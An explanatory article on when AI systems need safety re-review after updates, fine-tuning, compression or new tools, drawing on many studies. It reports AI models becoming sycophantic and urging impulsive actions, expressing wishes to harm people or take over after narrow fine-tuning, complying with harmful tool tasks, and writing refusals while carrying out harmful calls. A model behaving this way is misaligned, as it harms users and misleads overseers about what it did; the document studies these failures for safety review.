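# Re-evaluating AI systems after updates, fine-tuning or added tools

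## Models, systems and the kinds of change made to them

Re-evaluating an AI system means repeating all or part of its safety or legal review after it changes. Most AI products change often. Vendors retrain or replace the model inside them, product builders rewrite the model's instructions and connect it to other software, and the organisations that use the product change how their staff supervise it. Regulators, military lawyers, hospitals and AI companies therefore have to decide which changes require another review, and whether reviewers should examine only the part that changed or the whole product.

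### An assistant and its parts

Suppose a town council uses an AI assistant to answer letters from people who claim housing benefit. A software firm built the assistant and sold it to the council. The firm did not train the language model at its centre. It rents the model from a vendor and reaches it through an API, an interface through which one program calls another over the internet. Five other things surround the model:

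- a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every case;
- a document store with the council's rules and past correspondence, from which software selects passages and adds them to the model's input;
- two tools, programs that the model can set in motion: one looks up a claimant's record, the other amends the record and sends a letter;
- an output filter, a separate program that blocks any draft containing another person's data;
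- a caseworker at the council, who approves each letter and each amendment before it takes effect.

The *model* is the trained network alone, which in practice means its weights, the numbers set by training. Fine-tuning, which is further training on additional data, changes the weights, but rewriting the system prompt does not. A *component* is any part that someone could review separately, such as the model, the filter or one of the tools. The *scaffold*, or *harness*, is the software that runs the model in a loop, manages its memory and passes its requests to the tools. A *configuration* is one exact combination of model version, instructions, tools, safeguards and permissions. The *integrated system* is everything together as the council uses it, including the caseworker.

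A model tested alone usually has nothing to act on. If it wrongly writes that a claimant's benefit stops on Friday, the error only appears in a test log, but in the assistant it can lead to a letter being posted and a record being changed. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a test suite for AI agents (models that can take actions through software), separates model safety from agent safety for this reason. It treats agent safety as a property of the model working through a particular harness in a particular environment. Some hazards appear only when these parts are combined. For example, an outsider can plant instructions in a document that the software later retrieves, so a stored letter from a claimant could contain text that steers the model.

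The boundary of the integrated system is partly a matter of judgement. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, describes an imaginary hospital with four AI systems from different vendors, each of which has passed its own assessment. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. When the vendor of the scoring system recalibrates it on newer patients, its scores improve for the elderly, but the ward alarm may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. The council would face the same difficulty if its payment software acted on records that the assistant had amended.

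### Four layers of change

CERRE proposes sorting changes by the layer where they occur, to help regulators tell routine updates from changes that call for a new assessment. The EU's AI Act sets its legal threshold at a "substantial modification", broadly an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance or its assessed purpose. The table applies CERRE's four layers to the council's assistant.

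| Layer | Typical changes | Example | Who makes it | Who else hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuning, distillation into a smaller model, new kinds of input | A newer version goes live under the old name | Model vendor | The software firm, if it follows the vendor's notices |
| System around the model | New tools, new data sources, revised prompts or scaffold | A new line in the system prompt limits the length of letters | Software firm | Possibly nobody |
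| Safeguards | Filters, guardrails, safety thresholds | The filter becomes more lenient after complaints about blocked letters | Software firm | The council, which complained |
| Human and organisational arrangements | Oversight, monitoring duties, transfers of control | Routine letters go out without a caseworker's approval | Council | Neither the firm nor the vendor, unless a contract requires it |

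The model underlying a product can change if the product calls it by a general name, which the vendor can redirect to a newer version. Vendors often also offer dated names for fixed versions. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced one general name, DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine vendors in their sample offered versioned or dated names, but only two published a central list of the version each general name currently referred to.

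Customers who receive no notice can try to detect a change from outside. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and watched for shifts in the probabilities attached to a single fragment of output. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers, but had no record of true changes to check them against. Thirty-four of these involved open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and which customers might expect to stay fixed. One host, Nebius AI, told the researchers that it makes changes regularly and could not share details.

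Changes to the system around the model can be just as hard to see. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code, a programming assistant built on its own models, and users began to complain of worse answers. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. The changes did not affect customers who called the same models directly through the API. Anthropic had tested the new prompt line for several weeks without finding a problem. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic announced the lower reasoning default inside the product when it made the change, but published the full account of all three changes after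 it had undone or repaired them. Companies do not approve every such change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates put altered system prompts into Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

CERRE treats safeguards as a separate layer, while Abraham and Bucknall count filters as part of the system around the model. Separating them is useful in practice because a reviewer may have accepted a less reliable model because it had a filter behind it. A customer can also change safeguards unintentionally. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not, so a firm that switches between them gets different safeguards under the same model name.

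The user organisation has to pass information about the human layer back to the firm and the vendor. As CERRE reads the AI Act, a third party that modifies a system has no direct duty to notify the original provider, and a vendor with many API customers can hardly observe what each one does. Supervision can also weaken while the approval rule stays the same. A caseworker learns over months which drafts need a second look, but after an update that experience is of a version no longer in use. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe this as a loss of "calibrated reliance". They argue that announcing every change would overwhelm users with detail, and that without updates the system would fit the world less and less well. They therefore propose telling each group of users only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system.

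### What a review establishes

A reviewer might report that the council's assistant disclosed another claimant's data in none of 2,000 test cases, all run with model version 3.2, prompt revision 14, the rules in force on 1 March, both tools, the filter at its strict setting and a caseworker approving every letter. That is evidence about one configuration, under those conditions, at one time. If the firm replaces the model, the finding may well still hold, but someone has to give a reason for thinking so. The baseline for later comparisons is the last configuration that received a full review.

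*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical systems, holds that a credible claim about deployment specifies the configuration, the tasks, the environment, the people or programs with authority to act, the test conditions and the assumptions. The survey also distinguishes tests of one component, which isolate a particular mechanism, from tests of the integrated system, which capture how the parts, their timing and the people around them affect one another. Evidence about a component does not automatically apply to the integrated system, or the reverse.

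Several kinds of review produce or use such evidence:

- An *evaluation* measures how a model or system behaves on a set of tests.
- A *conformity assessment* is the procedure by which a provider shows, before a high-risk system goes on the EU market, that it meets the legal requirements.
- A *safety case*, or assurance case, is a structured argument that links a claim about safe use to its evidence and assumptions.
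- A *legal review* examines whether the law permits the intended use, as when a state reviews a new weapon.

Guidance on evaluation is still being developed in parts. NIST, the US standards institute, published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 with a draft for comment. *Towards Best Practices* covers automated tests of models and agents, and states that such tests cannot meet every aim of evaluation. NAAIMES (2026), an international network, published its guidance on automated evaluation in July. It excluded agent evaluations because the design of the scaffold and test environment raises further questions of method.

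Even a thorough vendor evaluation provides evidence about only one component of a system. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out that a vendor cannot anticipate what each application needs. For example, the council's letters might have to follow a fixed format that no vendor tests. Chishti and colleagues propose that the product builder write down the behaviour it requires, test each kind of risk separately, and hold back a new model version that falls short. In a small, partly manual trial of 25 prompts on seven Claude models, they found format failures that an overall score would have hidden. However, a builder can hold back a new version only if it knows about the version and is free to decline it.

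Outsiders often cannot tell whether the configuration in use is the one that reviewers tested. Seven of the nine vendors that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish quantitative safety results. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers could also call, and some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest results from several internal versions. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the published evaluation. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated versions that the report does not match to those names. A single rater scored the vendors from public material, and a co-author audited the evidence. The finding therefore covers only what outsiders can check, and the vendors may keep better records internally. Such a check seems technically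 feasible, since the hosting company Replicate already labels each version with a code computed from its contents, which lets a customer confirm that nothing has changed.

### Component review and system re-assessment

Two opposed positions follow on what to do after a change. *Component review* approves each part against its own specification and relies on those approvals when someone combines or replaces parts. If the vendor's new model meets the specification for the old one, the council's assistant keeps its approval. The attraction is that one careful examination can serve every product that uses the part, provided that the specifications capture whatever the parts need from one another. Repeating the whole review for every product after every update would cost far more, and might lead builders to put off improvements. CERRE, which does not argue for component review as such, gives a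 similar warning about reading "substantial modification" too broadly. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series in which its paper appeared.)

*System re-assessment* means reviewing the integrated system again after a change, in the configuration that people will use. The main argument for it is that behaviour can depend on the combination of parts, so approving each part separately may miss a danger that none of them shows alone. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 openly harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. With three attempts at each request, GPT-5.2 gave at least one harmful answer to 2% of the requests alone, 20% inside ChemToolAgent and 72% inside DrugAgent, although its weights were the same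 throughout. STELLA made no difference to GPT-5.2, and none of the five harnesses raised the rate for GPT-6-Luna. Because the result depended on the pairing of model and harness, Lee and colleagues want developers to repeat safety tests whenever the model, the system instructions, the tools or the software that coordinates them change. They do not yet know which parts of a harness cause the effect.

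## How updates and fine-tuning alter a model's safety behaviour

Experiments since 2023 mostly suggest that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can change whether it refuses harmful requests, although the size of the effect varies a great deal. Suppose the firm behind the council's assistant fine-tunes the model on several thousand of the council's old letters, so that new drafts follow the house style. The letters contain nothing dangerous, and the vendor has already tested whether the original model refuses harmful requests. A reviewer who carries those results over to the fine-tuned version and checks only the letters is assuming that the fine-tuning did not affect refusals.

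### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how fine-tuning on ordinary data affects refusals. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading commercial model from OpenAI, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a dataset for training models to follow instructions about images. Before and after one pass through the data, they gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that the vendors' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share of answers that received the worst score.

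| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals weakened in all five cases but did not disappear. They fell most for certain kinds of request, including those about malware and fraud. Training with larger steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened them further. Mixing examples of refusals into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses to between 20% and 22%, still about four times its rate before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues also showed that people can deliberately remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it.

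Both of those models are now obsolete, but newer ones have shown the same weakness. For *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 on just 100 Alpaca examples. Two of the versions had complied with none of the harmful test requests before fine-tuning, but afterwards one complied with 86% and the other with 60%. The researchers tested two useful skills in the same way, and the models lost far less of those. A firm that checked only whether its fine-tuned model still did its job could therefore miss most of the damage.

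Other studies found smaller losses of safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school mathematics substantially weakened safety in two small models, though less than training on harmful examples did, and that a protective training method prevented much of the loss. Rim and colleagues (2025) found that harmless fine-tuning raised harmful responses by only about 6.5% in models of the standard design. The content of the training data is therefore a poor guide to how much safety a model will lose. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) proposes confining updates to a region of the weights where a tested property provably holds, but most fine-tuning has no such guarantee.

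### Training models to act

To build an agent, developers often fine-tune a model on records of successfully completed tasks, such as navigating a website or writing and running code. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five models this way in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, using only harmless tasks. They then gave each model harmful coding tasks and counted how many it completed and how many it refused. The rest were tasks it attempted but did not finish.

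| Model | Harmful tasks completed, before and after | Harmful tasks refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4-9B | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

The first few words of a reply seem to be part of the explanation. When Llama-3.1-8B refused a harmful web task, its reply always began with "I cannot". The training examples showed agents carrying out their tasks, and after training the model was much more likely to begin its replies that way. Once a reply has begun by carrying out the request, the model tends to continue. This would also help explain why training on harmless data can make a model less safe, since the answers in an instruction collection such as Alpaca also start by helping.

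A model may complete more harmful tasks after training because it has become more capable, not because it has become more willing to do harm. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B finished only 2% of a set of harmless web tasks, so it probably failed at some harmful ones through lack of skill. On harmful web tasks, two of the three open models refused more often after training (up from 3% to 5% and from 3% to 13%), yet both completed at least twice as many as before. Either cause would give the council reason to worry. If its assistant becomes better at amending records, it may carry out a harmful request that it used to fail at, and a test that counts only refusals could still record an improvement.

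### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves on subjects that never appeared in the data. Betley and colleagues reported a case of this in 2025, which they called *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security flaws. When asked questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave disturbing answers, including some that expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. A control version trained on secure code did not give such answers.

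*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team's headline figure of 20% misaligned answers came from eight questions it had picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6%. A reviewer would still care about a 6% rate, but the difference shows how easily the choice of test questions can inflate the result.

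Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and twelve open models with up to 671 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then asked both to complete 240 sentences covering deception, violence, power and similar themes. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. One sentence began with a betrayal by someone trusted. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code wrote about going after the person with a gun.

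GPT-4o again showed the effect. Of the twelve open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters, and across all the models the effect tended to be larger in larger models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges that the effect is much less universal than the first report suggested. It cites another 2025 study of open models, by Dickson, in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned.

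These replications narrow the claim, but they do not show that fine-tuning left the other models unharmed. Schreiber and Goldstein measured the difference between the insecure and secure copies, which deliberately excludes any harm that both kinds of training cause. A model could lose some of its refusals under both and still count as free of emergent misalignment. Dickson's study suggests a related problem with controls, because the condition in which the insecure code served an educational purpose also produced more misaligned answers than the original model did.

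Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute it to overtraining. They saved copies of each model every few steps and found that most had nearly mastered the coding task before their other behaviour changed. In five of the seven training runs that produced the effect, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill. Giordani and colleagues (2025) think fine-tuning erodes the earlier safety training, because the altered model's internal activity comes to resemble that of the base model, which had not yet received that training. Both explanations could be right, since long fine-tuning could wear away the safety training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions it would later answer badly.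 If that holds more widely, reviewers could use it to decide where to test first.

Stopping training early helps less when the training data are closely related to the behaviour of concern. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve models on reckless medical advice, all twelve did worse on the alignment test, and no stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of the trained skill. Customers who fine-tune a vendor's model through an API often cannot inspect intermediate versions. For GPT-4o, the researchers used a much smaller training step instead of stopping early, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

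The council's letters are very different from deliberately flawed code. But a firm could accidentally train a model on data more like that code, such as an archive of old programs with security holes or years of letters that gave claimants wrong advice. Nobody would have labelled such data as harmful, and a test limited to letter-writing would probably not reveal a change in how the model responds to, for example, a claimant who threatens to hurt someone.

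### Compression

A model's weights can also change without any further training. *Quantization* makes a model smaller and cheaper to run by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values within its group. Third parties often do the conversion, and people commonly treat the result as the same model in a smaller file.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small models with the originals. The results went in different directions:

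- Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious. On 400 requests written to get round refusals, it complied with 35%, down from 45%. It also turned away more harmless requests written in the same style.
- Qwen2.5-3B showed no significant change on those requests. When its reply had already begun to comply with a harmful request, however, it carried on 24% of the time, up from 18%. Human labels put the increase higher, at 19 percentage points, but with a wide margin of error.
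- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

Kaya then altered the weights by random amounts of the same overall size. Individual random versions shifted in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. The effect therefore came from the particular pattern of rounding. Two copies of Qwen2.5-3B had the same number of bits per weight but were made with different conversion software, and only one behaved differently from the original. A reviewer could not have told them apart by file size, and the usual quality check, which measures how well a copy predicts ordinary text, did not identify the affected copies. Kaya concludes that each copy needs its own comparison with the original. The evidence comes from models far smaller than those behind most commercial assistants, and one person labelled the replies.

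In the same experiment, storing the weights at 8 bits left the overall rate of harmful replies about the same but changed the verdict on between 3% and 10% of individual prompts. Treating every changed verdict as a fault would raise many false alarms, so regression tests have to compare rates over a large set of prompts.

Heavier compression has produced larger effects. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), compression to 3 bits led to biased answers on between 6% and 21% of the test items that had previously drawn unbiased ones, and standard quality measures did not detect the change. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) examined a setting that compresses a model's working memory while it writes a reply, without changing the weights. Safety behaviour broke down at different points across eleven models, ranging from 6 bits to 2 bits, so no single level of compression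 was safe for all of them. A hosting company could change such a setting and truthfully tell its customers that the model was the same.

### Changes between versions of ChatGPT

Laboratory experiments isolate one change at a time, but vendors usually make several at once, and outsiders see only the result. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. In a test of identifying prime numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%.

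The first version of the paper attracted wide attention with a more dramatic figure. GPT-4's accuracy on a test made up only of primes had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that a test without composite numbers could not measure skill. In their view, the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so the update had changed the model's default answer and there was no evidence of lost capability. They added that a slightly different prompt might be needed to bring the capability out.

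Results in the revised paper, which tested equal numbers of primes and composites, support part of the criticism. The June version of GPT-4 called nearly every number composite. It had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4, which is consistent with a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. But the March version scored 84% on the balanced test, so it cannot simply have been guessing "prime", which would have scored 50%.

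Much of this dispute has little bearing on whether to repeat a review, because a product sends the model a fixed prompt and acts on the reply. If the council's assistant relied on the model to work through a claimant's income step by step, and an update made it answer in one word, the council would make worse decisions even if a better prompt could restore the old performance. The changes were not all for the worse. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June than in March, a shift towards caution that a safety reviewer might welcome and some users would find unhelpful.

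### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update gives a rare view of a vendor's own review. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was markedly *sycophantic*, meaning that it aimed to please the user. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged the risks of harm to mental health and emotional over-reliance.

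OpenAI's update to GPT‑4o combined several changes, meant partly to make better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment. Its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem simply to too much attention to short-term feedback.

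OpenAI had reviewed the update before releasing it. The results of automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety checks, which could block a release, dealt mainly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and those who received it seemed to like it. Staff with long experience of the models also talked to it. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody listed sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related issues, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured it.

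The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the unease of a few testers. It released the update because users in the A/B test responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was poorly suited to settling the matter because it measured whether users liked the model, and the model's fault was that its answers were too geared towards pleasing them.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it announced several changes to its review process:

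- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good.
- Release tests will include sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing will carry more weight in the final decision, and some updates will first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- OpenAI will announce updates, including subtle ones, and describe their known limitations. It had not drawn attention to this one because it expected the effect to be slight.

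The episode is evidence against approving changes separately, because OpenAI had tested the individual changes and thought their combination was to blame. But testing the combined model before release did not catch the problem either, and repeating the same tests would have given the same favourable result, because OpenAI had no test for the behaviour that went wrong. Anthropic's new prompt line in Claude Code had likewise passed its tests before users complained.

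### How often routine updates cause serious harm

Many experiments have found unintended effects outside the trained task, but how often these occur in practice is unknown. Researchers chose the models and data to find out whether an effect could occur. Most tested the model alone, without the filters, tools and caseworkers that can prevent harm or make it worse.

Deployed updates also provide little data on how often an update makes a model less safe. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and its account of the April failure gives no figure for how much more sycophantic the model became or how many people it harmed. Five updates to one product, only one of them fully explained, are too few to estimate how often such failures occur. The publicly known cases are also the ones users noticed, and users could easily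 miss a small rise in harmful answers to rare questions. An estimate would need results from the same safety tests before and after a large number of ordinary updates, together with records of any harm that followed. Vendors that test each version before release, as OpenAI says it does, presumably already have many of those test results.

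## How tools, memory and settings alter behaviour when the model stays the same

The software firm behind the council's assistant could avoid the effects of retraining by renting one dated version of the model and never switching to another. The original review could still go out of date even though the weights stay the same, because it covers more than the weights. Tools, memory and settings can increase what a model is able to do, change what it is inclined to do, and change what its mistakes can cause. The evidence for these effects comes from different kinds of test and is stronger for some than for others.

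### Capability: one model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, on the ARC-AGI-3 test. The test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and is scored on its efficiency compared with that of people. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

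The harnesses differed in what the model could retain between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction, which summarises a conversation when it grows too long. The two headline scores also came from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table compares the harnesses level by level.

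| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Even with no reasoning effort, Astra with the Provider Adapter beat its best Standard score by 34 points. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run cost about $17,300 and the Standard run about $26,100. A product builder could easily make this kind of change to save money, without thinking of it as a change to what the product can do.

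OpenAI had described the cause in July, when it investigated low scores for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every turn. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support this finding.

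Both of Astra's scores depend on software as well as the model, because a model cannot play the games without software to show it the board and pass on its moves. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a fair way to compare developers, since every model gets the same plain interface. It treats the Provider Adapter as a separate test of how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. In a third set-up, Astra could write and run code, and it built its own planners and search programs for individual games. ARC Prize describes that result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

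Using scores from different harnesses can badly distort a comparison between versions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from a different harness, the Standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness. A reviewer comparing a new version with its baseline would make the same mistake if the product builder had changed the harness in between.

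*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) had already estimated the size of such gains by converting improvements on different tests into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. If a model trained with an amount of computing C reaches a certain score with the help of some technique, and a model without the technique would need an amount C′ to reach it, the gain is C′/C. For example, a model called Toolformer, which could use a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

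Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, but many of them, including Toolformer, required some fine-tuning, so not all of these results apply to a model whose weights stay fixed. Among the techniques that left the weights unchanged, asking the model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many tests, and an agent scaffold gave a gain of more than 10 on a programming test. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one test is also weak evidence of a gain on others, since a calculator does not help a model write letters.

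### Inclination: from chatbot to agent

A model that can do more with tools may still refuse harmful requests. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools affect refusals by giving eight open-weight models the same harmful requests in several settings. The requests came from AgentHarm, a public test that pairs harmful tasks with the functions an agent would call to carry them out. They began with an ordinary chat and then added one thing at a time: a system prompt that encouraged the model to use tools, a list of real tools with an instruction to reply in words anyway, and finally an instruction to carry out the request. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused.

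| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools listed, told to reply in words | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
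| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

The agent prompt alone made little consistent difference to refusals. Refusals fell in all eight models when tools were added, and fell again when the researchers told the models to act. The models could still recognise harm, since the researchers could detect this in their internal activity. With tools available, a request apparently had to look considerably worse before a model refused it. Some of the difference in refusals could come from the scoring, because another model judged the chat replies while a program checked for tool calls in the later conditions.

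In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matched prompts in chat and with tools. The prompts covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and the researchers used fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as those missing an approval. The models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. Of the requests a model had refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The same rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, so false alarms explain little of this. However, only the tool prompts named particular tools, so the wording changed along with the access to tools.

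A model can have a low rate of unsafe calls because it rarely uses tools, rather than because it has good judgement. Command R 7B had the lowest rate in the study, but it used a tool in only 11% of harmful cases, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also often failed to use tools for harmless requests, and rewriting its system prompt to make it more useful might well lead it to do more harm. When Gupta and colleagues encouraged the model to use its tools, the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls rose from 8% to 18%. A safety reminder brought it down to 4%. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that the wording of the system prompt also affected leading commercial models, changing the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by between 21 and 57 percentage points.

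A model can also refuse a request in writing while carrying it out. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), open-weight models wrote a refusal in the same turn as 33.6% of their harmful tool calls. If the council's caseworkers read only the assistant's replies, they could see a proper refusal while the assistant was amending the record. A test of the integrated system therefore has to log the assistant's actions as well as its text.

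Tools that only fetch information may have a similar effect. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that models refused less often on four benchmarks when they could retrieve outside material, and that safety instructions only partly reversed this. According to the paper, this is probably because instructions to search and summarise direct the model towards finishing the task. The models it names are small by current standards, but the finding is relevant to the council's assistant, which retrieves documents for every letter it writes.

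The best evidence that scaffolds can leave a model's safety largely unchanged comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). This preregistered study scored 60,112 answers from six leading models, tested directly and inside three scaffolds. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the margin set beforehand for calling results equivalent. The third, which split each question into parts for separate copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. Much of that drop seems to be an artefact of question format, because splitting the questions removed the multiple-choice options from most of the parts. Switching between multiple-choice and open questions was enough to move scores by roughly 5 to 20 points, partly because the two formats were scored differently.

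This weakens any general claim that scaffolds make models less safe, but it is weaker support for a firm that wants to skip a new test, because the averages obscured large differences between models. Under the third scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse on a test of sycophancy, while Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better on the same questions. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. He measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, whereas the studies that found the largest effects measured harmful actions. The two sets of results could both be right if a scaffold that only reorganises the model's thinking matters less than a tool that lets it act.

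### Memory that builds up in use

Many agents now keep notes between sessions so that users do not have to repeat their preferences. This complicates reviews, because the configuration changes as people use the product, even when nobody releases an update.

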